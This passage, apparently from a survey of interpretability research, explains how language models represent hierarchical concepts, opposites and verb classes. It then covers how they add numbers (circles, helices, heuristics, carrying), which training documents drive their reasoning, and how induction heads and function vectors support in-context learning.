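Park and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They used 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated each group's vector from some of its words and tested it on the rest. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members of the group and 0 for other words. The remaining nouns scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. The pattern disappeared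 when they shuffled the word vectors.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the perpendicular directions turn up practically everywhere, even where they should not. To see how this can happen, suppose that all word vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and that a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Take any ten words and any four of those ten. The dot product of the two averages is 4 × 1/10 × 1/4 = 1/10, and the dot product of the ten-word average with itself is 10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10. The difference between the averages is therefore perpendicular to the ten-word average, even if the ten words have nothing in common.

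Word vectors in a real model are not all perpendicular, but random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other. Perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that a model represents a hierarchy. The result with held-out words is better evidence, because the average of ten random words would not help identify an eleventh.

The method also covers only the model's output vocabulary and concepts that fit in a single token. For instance, it cannot represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) extends the method to such cases by mapping the activation for the specific item in an earlier layer to the activation for the general concept in a later layer.

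### Opposites in several languages

"Opposite" is a relation between words, so a list of words can't define it. In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the same circuit was active in all three languages. Features for smallness and opposites activated features for largeness, and separate features for the language of the prompt helped determine which word the model produced.

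The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in each of the three languages. When they instead replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model gave the word for "cold". The model can therefore change the relation, the word and the language separately, which it could not do if it had only memorised pairs of opposites in each language. The synonym features had to be several times more active than usual to have this effect, so the intervention does not closely imitate normal processing.

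Larger models also seem to share more of their features between languages. Anthropic reported that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

### Word classes before words

A model could learn an abstraction by first memorising how individual words behave and only later learning what they have in common. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) tested this on 450 copies of GPT-2 Small saved during training. They compared verbs of giving, such as "give" and "sell", with verbs of motion, such as "go" and "flee". The next word after "gave it to the" is likely to be a recipient such as "family", whereas after "went to the" it is likely to be a place such as "airport".

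For each saved copy of the model, the researchers measured how much its predictions differed between each pair of verbs. The two classes separated about 50 training steps before verbs within a class began to differ. If the model had learned one verb at a time, verbs in the same class, such as "give" and "sell", should have differed first. In a second comparison, between verbs such as "speak" and verbs such as "spray", the classes began to separate at the same time as verbs within a class began to differ. In simple word counts, however, differences between individual verbs appeared before clear classes did.

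Other grammatical abstractions appeared in the same order in three separate training runs. The model began to distinguish verbs that take an object from those that do not within the first 100 steps, and it began to separate the verb classes soon afterwards. It learned relative clauses, as in "the person that they sold the land to", later. It learned them at around step 950 for verbs such as "speak" but only at around step 1,900 for verbs such as "give", so its first concept of a relative clause was narrower than a grammarian's.

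Learning happened in the opposite order in the small two-hop model, which memorised answers long before it could combine facts. Verb classes help with predictions throughout ordinary text, which may be why the model in this study learns them so early. The study covers one small model trained on English, so larger models may learn differently.

### Rules of invented languages

Verb classes could still be summaries of which words tend to occur together. Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots", and the strongest version of this criticism is that surface patterns like these explain everything the models do. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested that claim in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) by asking models for text that ordinary word patterns make unlikely. They described the rules of invented languages in plain English, gave no examples, and collected 50 answers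 per rule from each model.

In one test, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. When GPT-4o was asked to write an ordinary English story, these pairs made up a median of 0.2 per cent of the letter pairs in its answers. When the prompt described them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the median was 57 per cent. The list was the same both times, so seeing the letters cannot alone explain the difference. Llama 3, which had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two prompts.

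Under another rule, models had to add an irrelevant verb to each main verb and mark it with the ending "-qw". When the prompt also required the two verbs to be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar verbs.

The hardest rule was a translation with about 17 constraints, in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a scale where 1 means an answer's character sequences match those of the correct answer, Qwen3 had a median score of 0.65 when it could write out its reasoning. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored zero.

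The prompts supplied the rules, but the models had to learn in training what "past tense" or "unrelated" means, then apply it to forms that were almost certainly not in their training data. This is strong evidence against explaining the results only by which words occur together. It is weaker evidence about what happens inside the models, because by far the best translations came from a model that wrote out its steps. The sharp drop on the last rule also suggests that these models still depended heavily on familiar forms.

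### Why directions form

Language models may learn hierarchies of concepts simply from which words appear near each other. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to occur together more often. The theory assumes that the tendency of two words to occur together depends only on their distance in the hierarchy, and that the hierarchy is a regular tree.

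Suppose a table gives each word a score of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its closest relative and 0.1 with the others:

| | bird | fish | flower | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| fish | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| flower | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| tree | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Word2vec, which is older and much simpler than a language model, builds word vectors from the strongest patterns, or eigenvectors, in such a table. Multiplying the table by an eigenvector gives the same eigenvector multiplied by a number, which is the pattern's strength. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, has a strength of 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.2. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates birds from fish, has a strength of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The broad distinction therefore gets a stronger direction than the fine one.

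Nava and Wyart prove that the same ordering holds for larger trees, and they found it in both word2vec and Gemma 2B's output vectors. A model can therefore learn the geometry of a hierarchy without a mechanism specifically for hierarchies.

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) ask when a direction becomes consistent across contexts. Their simplest network learns about squares and circles that are either red or blue. They take the difference between the average activations for squares and circles, once for red shapes and once for blue. Their abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between these two differences, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

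We can write the two differences as *s* + *i* and *s* − *i*, where *s* is the part that is the same for both colours and *i* is the part that depends on colour. If *s* and *i* are perpendicular, then

α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), where ν = |*i*|² / |*s*|²

The ratio ν can also describe the inputs (ν<sub>x</sub>) and the answers that the network has to learn (ν<sub>y</sub>). Yang and colleagues prove that training ends at

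α = (1 − √(ν<sub>x</sub>ν<sub>y</sub>)) / (1 + √(ν<sub>x</sub>ν<sub>y</sub>))

If ν<sub>x</sub> is 0.25 and ν<sub>y</sub> is 0.04, the score is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, compared with 0.6 for the inputs alone. If shape affects the answers in exactly the same way for both colours, ν<sub>y</sub> is zero and the differences become parallel, however much they diverged in the inputs. More layers bring the score closer to that of the answers. If the network's parameters start out very small, the score can rise almost to 1 and stay there for a long time before falling to its final value.

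These exact results assume only two concepts, each with two values, and data that are symmetric between them. They also assume a linear network that learns by reducing squared error and whose last layer is always perfectly adjusted to the layers before it. Language models do not meet these conditions, and the next word in a text is a much noisier target than a label such as "square".

One prediction did hold in a language model. An extended version of the theory, for very wide networks, predicts that common nonlinear steps can weaken the alignment of directions but cannot improve it. Yang and colleagues tested this in Gemma 4 E2B on 18 concepts. Each concept was a pair of languages, such as English and Spanish, represented by 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". When they removed the nonlinear step from one MLP, the directions became more parallel for all 18 concepts, and probes became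 about 1 percentage point more accurate on average.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, offer an account of what the directions measure. They assume that hidden concepts such as topic, tense and sentiment, each with a limited number of values, give rise to the text. A model trained to predict the next token then has activations of roughly the form

activation ≈ *A* × (list of log-probabilities of the concepts, given the text so far) + *b*

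where *A* is a fixed matrix and *b* a fixed vector. Each possible value of a concept has its own direction, and the activation moves along that direction as the value becomes more probable. Because the scale is logarithmic, a rise in the probability of French from 0.001 to 0.01 counts for as much as a rise from 0.01 to 0.1.

The proof requires the differences between the model's word vectors to cover every dimension of the activation. It also requires that the text so far almost determines the value of every concept, and that the likely concepts differ little between possible next tokens. A text usually makes its language and tense clear, but it may leave open whether an act was just. Liu and colleagues assume from the start that concepts people can interpret generate the text, so their result cannot establish this.

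The theory suggests a better way to extract concepts. A log-probability of zero means that a concept is certainly present, whereas a zero in a sparse autoencoder means that a feature is absent. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the training penalty so that it favours having few probable concepts rather than few nonzero entries. On 27 concepts with matched examples, their features correlated with supervised estimates at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders. In tests on 113 classification datasets with few training examples, the new features often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant.

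### Features that split, vary or curve

The features that researchers find depend partly on the autoencoder they use. A larger autoencoder may split one general feature into several narrower ones.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why a specific feature can replace a general one, so that an "animal" feature is inactive on text about dogs. Suppose the activation for "dog" extends 3 units in a general animal direction and 4 units in a perpendicular direction specific to dogs. Recording both takes two entries with a total size of 7. A single entry for the combined direction has a size of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and reconstructs the activation equally well, so training favours it if the autoencoder has room for another feature. The model may therefore still represent a dog as an animal when the "animal" feature is inactive.

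The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. *From Found to Designed* (Shani, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Paulo and Belrose in which only a fraction of features consistently reappeared when training started from a different random seed. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the features that do reappear are mostly a small set that matters to how the model functions. An isolated feature is therefore poor evidence of a concept unless an intervention confirms its role or it reappears in another autoencoder.

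Some concepts need more than one dimension. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points to research on such features, and Nava and Wyart describe a theory that predicts that the months of the year form a circle and cities form a map. A circle, which needs two dimensions, can keep the months in order and also place December next to January. A line cannot do both because it has two ends. On a circle, the step from January to February points the opposite way from the step from July to August. "One month later" is therefore a rotation, and no single vector can represent it the way (1, 0) represented the difference between "king" and "queen".

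### How close these are to human concepts

Shani argues that recovered features fall far short of human concepts. In cognitive science, a concept is a mental representation that stays stable over time and from person to person, and that people can combine with other concepts in new ways. A language model's design does not require its features to be stable or to combine systematically. Shani cites evidence that transformers often rely on memorised patterns and do worse as tasks require more complex combinations. Shani proposes building explicit concepts into models instead of searching for them after training.

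The instability of features is weaker evidence for this argument than it seems, because a second autoencoder trained on the same model may divide the activations differently even though the model has not changed. The experiment with opposites also shows a model combining a relation, a word and a language in ways that no memorised list would allow.

Shani's point about systematic combination is harder to answer. The small two-hop model could not use a fact as the second step until it had been trained on examples that combined that fact with others. Most of the models that Zimmerman and colleagues tested failed when they had to apply many rules at once. Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some abstraction exists, not that it amounts to human understanding.

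The evidence is also much better for some ideas than for others. For toxicity, the closest result so far is the "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI found in GPT-4o, but it represents a type of speaker more than the idea of toxicity. Justice is harder to study with these methods. Liu and colleagues note that even human annotators struggle to write pairs of texts that differ in a single concept, and for justice they would first have to agree on which text in each pair was just.

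## Learning to add

A sum has one right answer, so researchers can give a model every pair of numbers up to 99, check each answer and compare what happens inside the model with known ways of adding. Partly for this reason, they know more about how language models add than about how the models perform any other skill they learn.

Correct answers alone don't show that a model can add. There are only 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100, few enough for a large model to memorise.

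### Numbers on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a network that first memorised sums and then learned to add. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7 (120 − 113). The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

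It soon answered all the training sums correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. The small two-hop model showed it with facts.

The researchers analysed the finished network's parameters and found that it treats numbers as angles. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and because a full turn leads back to the start, the count returns to 0 without any extra step. The network turns each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number. Its attention heads and MLP then combine the two numbers according to the identities

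cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

Finally, the network gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.

We can follow these steps by hand for 3 + 4 modulo 5, which should give 2. With five numbers on the circle and *k* = 1, adjacent numbers are 72° apart.

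| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

The cosine of the sum is (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and its sine is (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, which is two steps around the circle. The scores for the answers 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the network would choose 2.

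With 113 numbers, one circle is not enough. When *k* is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. When *k* is 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network uses five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. The right answer gets the highest total because it is the only one that scores highly on every circle.

Interventions confirmed that the network depends on these five circles. Removing any one of them from its output raised the prediction penalty considerably. Removing everything else lowered the penalty by 70 per cent, so the other components had been making the answers slightly worse.

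Other researchers trained similar transformers on the same kind of task and found that some used a different algorithm, which they called "Pizza", on the same circles.

### Progress before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they used two progress measures to look for traces of it in copies of the network saved during training. The restricted loss is the prediction penalty when only the five circles contribute to the output, so it falls as the circle method improves. The excluded loss is the penalty on the training sums when the five circles are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circles for sums it had memorised.

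For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary results barely changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually building the circle method while still failing on new sums. Its accuracy jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as it shed the memorised answers.

Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps pulling every parameter towards zero, pushed the network to discard its memorised answers. The circle method needs smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar technique, the network never generalised. With enough training data, accuracy on new sums improved along with accuracy on the training sums, with no delay.

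Researchers later developed this into a theory in which a memorising circuit competes with a general one. According to Barez and colleagues, the theory correctly predicted that a network can also lose a general solution it has learned, or learn one only partly.

An abrupt change in accuracy can therefore come from a gradual change inside the network. This does not show what causes the jumps in large models' scores on arithmetic benchmarks. Nanda and colleagues could define their measures only after working out the algorithm the network had learned, which took a lot of manual effort even for a one-layer network. They also could not use the measures to predict when the jump would come.

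### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model learns to add from ordinary text while learning many other things, and its sums do not wrap around at 113. Lindsey and colleagues used the same method as in the capital of Texas example to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". They found two main paths that run in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which in turn activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

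At school, children learn to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Claude's last-digit path produces the 5 without carrying anything, because the other path supplies the tens by estimating the sum. The estimate can be rough, since numbers ending in 5 are ten apart and the correct sum will be the closest one to any estimate less than 5 away from it.

The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs such entries because no feature can detect a particular sum directly from the two digits. A feature adds a contribution from each digit and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The same four contributions make up the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so at least one of those totals must also be positive. The feature would therefore respond to a sum of 4 or 6 as well as 5. Features for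 particular pairs of digits avoid this problem, and a later feature can then respond to any pair that makes 5.

The two paths are fairly independent. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the estimate hardly changed, but the model answered 98. The last digit, 8, is what it would get by adding 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, and adding 6 to 6 would have given a last digit of 2, so the exact wrong digit may not mean much.

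When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. This description was wrong, although models fine-tuned on gambles could accurately report how willing they were to take risks. Nothing in training forced Claude's explanation to match its computation. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and it learned to add because correct sums lowered the prediction penalty.

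The same table entry for 6 and 9 is active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the model has to predict a year ending in 5. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In another example, the model had to predict the end time of an astronomical measurement that began at minute 6 and was likely to last 39 minutes.

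The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", it produces 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default, but when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, they also feed the 9 into the next step. The model combines steps in the same general way when it answers the two-hop questions, but the arithmetic is harder to explain as a memorised answer because the same parts work in so many settings.

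### A helix of numbers

The trace of 36 + 59 shows which features take part in one sum. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represent numbers. GPT-J correctly answered 80.5 per cent of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, Pythia-6.9B answered 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0 per cent.

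In all three, the activation for a number *a* is roughly a fixed matrix times a list of nine values. The first is *a* itself. The others are

cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each value of *T* corresponds to a circle that the numbers go around once every *T* steps. The circle for 10 represents the last digit, and the circle for 2 represents whether the number is even. A line and one circle make a helix. With the circle for 10, the helix is like a spiral staircase with 3, 13 and 23 directly above one another. With four circles, the shape has too many dimensions to picture, but Kantamneni and Tegmark still call it a helix.

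To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave a model a sum, replaced the activation for the first number with the helix's approximation of the activation for a different number, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the real activation for the new number and 3.09 with a smooth curve without circles. Removing the helix from the activation hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the whole activation.

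Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation in GPT-J. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. They call this the "Clock" algorithm because it resembles the way the modulo-113 network adds angles.

Circles may make addition more accurate than a line alone. On a line from 0 to 198, the points for 94, 95 and 96 are so close together that a little noise could make one look like another, but on the circle for 10, each is 36° from the next. Preliminary tests suggested that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it used only the line.

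The account is weak at its central step, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model does the multiplication of sines and cosines that the identity requires. There is good evidence that the helix for the sum appears, but it had less effect in Llama than in the other two models. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, a general-purpose summary of the activation did better than the helix.

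### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons and concluded that language models have no single method of doing arithmetic. The paper studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

Only about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers of Llama 3 8B mattered much for any one operation. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call such patterns heuristics, and could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to them. For 226 − 68, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Another might respond because the first number is even. Many neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, so it ends up with the highest score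 even though no single neuron determines the answer.

If the account is right, switching off a heuristic should mainly harm the sums it applies to. On average, accuracy on those sums fell by 29 percentage points from 95 per cent, while accuracy on other sums fell less. The drop was only partial because other heuristics still supported the right answer. When the researchers switched off neurons from all the heuristics that applied to a particular sum, accuracy fell much further.

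The account also helps to explain mistakes. When Llama got a sum wrong, the neurons that applied to it gave the correct answer a little less total support than when it got a sum right. The mistakes were not due to too few heuristics applying, since slightly more neurons applied to the sums it got wrong.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model saved throughout training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether it had started by memorising answers, like the modulo-113 network. They found no sign of this. After 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, the earliest stage at which the model did arithmetic well, it already depended on heuristics, and it built up the final set gradually. They did not examine the model before that point, so it may have memorised answers earlier.

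### Whether the two accounts fit together

The two accounts mostly describe different parts of the same process, although they conflict on whether there is an algorithm. The helix describes how a model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what its neurons do with them. A neuron that follows the sum around the circle for 10 is most active at one last digit. If it responds only near that peak, it acts as a heuristic for, say, sums ending in 5. A neuron that follows the circle for 100 picks out a range of sums instead. Kantamneni and Tegmark found these periodic patterns in GPT-J's neurons, and replacing the neurons' real inputs with waves fitted to them preserved about 75 per cent of the performance.

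*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) connects the two accounts more directly. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that fall into clusters, each computing the sum on a circle of one size. The model uses the same neurons to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. This was unexpected, because models represent months on a circle of 12 and weekdays on a circle of 7, which would seem ideal for adding months and weekdays.

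*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) illustrates the finding with the example of working out which month is six months after August. The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, which stands for February. On the circle for 5, 14 is in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, so the model needs the circle for 20 to tell them apart. The modulo-113 network also combines several circles to rule out answers that one circle would allow.

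Some disagreement remains about how much the circles explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard them as only part of a more complex mechanism, and the Anthropic team found important features in Claude that circles do not describe well, such as one for sums that begin with 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods that a model uses together. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic as an open problem. It is partly a matter of definition whether a set of neurons that adds on several circles at once counts as an algorithm.

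Circles in the activations are, on their own, weak evidence that a model uses them to add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found similar periodic patterns in transformers, in language models of other designs, and even in older sets of word vectors, which cannot add. The patterns also remained after changes to the training text that made probes less accurate. A model may therefore acquire circles from how numbers occur in text and only later learn to add with them.

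Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, retested the three models from the helix study against a stricter standard. For each quantity, such as the last digit of the answer, they checked whether a probe could find it, whether its values formed a definite shape, whether that shape belonged to the quantity itself, and whether the model's answer depended on it. The best-supported shape was often a helix whose radius changes with the number, which refines the earlier account.

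The third question eliminated most candidates. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape that seems to represent the 1 may instead represent the 21. Kumar and colleagues removed such related quantities from the activations and checked whether the evidence for the shape grew stronger. It did not in 81 per cent of 1,330 cases, and only 46 cases passed on all four questions. The shapes that failed the third question still affected the answer about as often as the others. Removing all the tested shapes lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12.6 for removing everything that the probes had found. The researchers examined only the last token before the answer, whereas much of the best evidence for the helix comes from the tokens of the numbers being added.

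### Longer sums and carrying

The models in these studies read a number such as 95 as one token. Many others read and write numbers one digit at a time. When they add, they write the leftmost digit of the answer first, before they have written any of the digits that determine what to carry. People avoid this problem by starting from the right.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, which they asked to add three 10-digit numbers. A shorter sum shows the difficulty. To begin the answer to 123 + 392 + 136, the model has to add the hundreds, 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and also anticipate the carry. The tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so the amount coming from the right is

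14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The whole part, 1, is the carry, and the answer begins with 6.

According to Wen and colleagues, the model estimates this amount as a continuous quantity, with some error, and then rounds it down. An error of 0.03 doesn't matter when the amount is 1.51, but when it is 0.98, the error can push the estimate above 1, so the model carries 1 instead of 0 and the digit is too high by one. This explains why models' answers are so often wrong by exactly one, and the mistakes did cluster where the theory predicts. In the last layer, the activations also changed smoothly with the amount, and those for wrong answers tended to lie between the groups for neighbouring digits.

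Separate probes could often recover the correct column total and carry from the activation even when the model wrote the wrong digit. Wen and colleagues could correct many of the model's mistakes by checking the two against each other. So the model had the right components but went wrong in the final step. As with 36 + 59, it seems to combine an exact result for one digit with an estimate of the rest.

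### Procedures in the training text

None of this shows which training documents taught the models to calculate. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this question in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, and wrote out its steps for the mathematical ones. The mathematical tasks were simple, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line between two points.

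The direct way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, which is impossible for millions of documents. Ruis and colleagues estimated the effect instead:

influence = −∇*f* · *H*⁻¹∇*L*

Here *L* is the prediction penalty on the document and *f* is the log-probability of the model's answer. The symbol ∇ stands for how a quantity changes as each parameter changes, and *H* describes how the overall training penalty curves around the final parameters. The term −*H*⁻¹∇*L* estimates how the parameters would shift if the document counted slightly more in training, and multiplying by ∇*f* gives the effect of that shift on the answer's log-probability.

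The researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents in this way for every question. The answer to a factual question appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger, whose questions were more obscure. Answers to the mathematical questions appeared there only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. However, for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents.

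The documents that influenced answers to math questions often showed how to do the calculation with other numbers. For slope questions, they included a JavaScript function that divides the difference in *y* by the difference in *x*. Documents giving the method in code or equations ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, which was rarely true of factual questions. Some of this overlap came from how the steps were laid out, but control questions that looked alike and needed no reasoning mostly lacked it.

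This is good evidence that the models learned methods rather than looking up whole solutions. The main doubt is that the sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic, particularly since the highly ranked documents were so relevant. They also left out the fine-tuning data, which may have taught the models how to set out their steps.

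The finding applies to written reasoning and may not extend to sums that a model answers without writing out steps. Claude could describe the school method but did not use it to add 36 and 59. A model that writes out its steps can follow a method from its training text, but it must still produce each small result, such as 3 × 7 = 21, in a single step. The study does not show whether the model calculates these results or remembers them.

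## Picking up a task from examples

A model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, clean:", it will probably continue with "dirty", although the prompt never mentions opposites. The model's parameters do not change while it does this, so anything it infers about the task exists only in its activations. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it attracted wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3.

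During training, a model learns how to use examples of a task, but the examples themselves appear only in the prompt. The models that identified City 50337 inferred its identity from thousands of training examples, whereas a model picking up a task from its prompt has only a few lines of text.

### Copying what came next

The simplest kind of in-context learning is continuing a repeated sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) traced this skill to pairs of attention heads in different layers. If the text so far is "A B C A", where each letter stands for any token, B is a reasonable guess for the next token because it followed A last time.

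The head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it. Every position then holds its own token and a label for the one before:

| Position | Token | Label from the earlier head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none |
| 2 | B | A |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | A | C |

The head in the later layer, called an induction head, forms its query from the token at position 4, which is A. It compares this query with the labels instead of the tokens, and only position 2 has the label A. The head copies the token at that position, B, which makes the model more likely to produce B.

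Neither head has this skill alone. The earlier head only moves information forward one position. Without the labels, the later head could find the first A but would copy A, because a head copies from the position it attends to. Heads in the same layer run at once, so a model with one layer cannot feed one head's output into another. Olsson and colleagues found that one-layer models never form induction heads.

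*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tested this division of labour in a small model that had to choose between two labels in its prompt. Cutting the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output, while leaving the second layer's computation intact, lowered accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent. The first-layer heads therefore contribute almost entirely through the second layer.

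The circuit works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training. It is a general rule, unlike the memorised entry for 6 and 9 in Claude's addition table.

### A jump early in training

If a model uses what it has already read, it should predict the 500th token of a text better than the 50th. Olsson and colleagues measured how much lower the prediction penalty was at the 500th token than at the 50th during the training of 34 models. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than about 0.2 bits to about 0.6 bits between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed nearly constant. Induction heads formed while the gap was growing.

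The models' predictions changed as expected. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. It became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage.

The timing does not prove that induction heads caused the jump. The models might have learned at that point to combine layers in many ways, of which induction heads were only one. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the design so that each head could mix two keys:

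new key = *s* × key at this position + (1 − *s*) × key at the previous position

The model learns *s*, a value between 0 and 1, during training. The mixed key lets a head get the label it needs without using an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models also showed the jump, and deeper models showed it sooner. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning by this measure.

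The evidence for large models is weaker, because Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest ones. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they did find induction heads that match by meaning as well as by exact token. One attended to the corresponding words in a translation. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. The researchers suggested that such approximate matching might account for most in-context learning in large models.

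Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that the training time a simplified transformer needs to form an induction head grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the training time.

### A vector for "give the antonym"

Copying from the prompt cannot produce an answer, such as "dirty", that does not appear there. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a representation of the task itself. They gave GPT-J prompts with ten examples of a task, such as giving antonyms, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompts no longer showed a consistent task. As the model processed these shuffled prompts, they inserted the average output of one head at a time and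 measured how much more probable the right answer became.

Ten heads, mostly in the early-middle layers, had the largest effect across tasks. Adding their average outputs for one task gives what Todd and colleagues call a function vector:

*v* = *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>10</sub>

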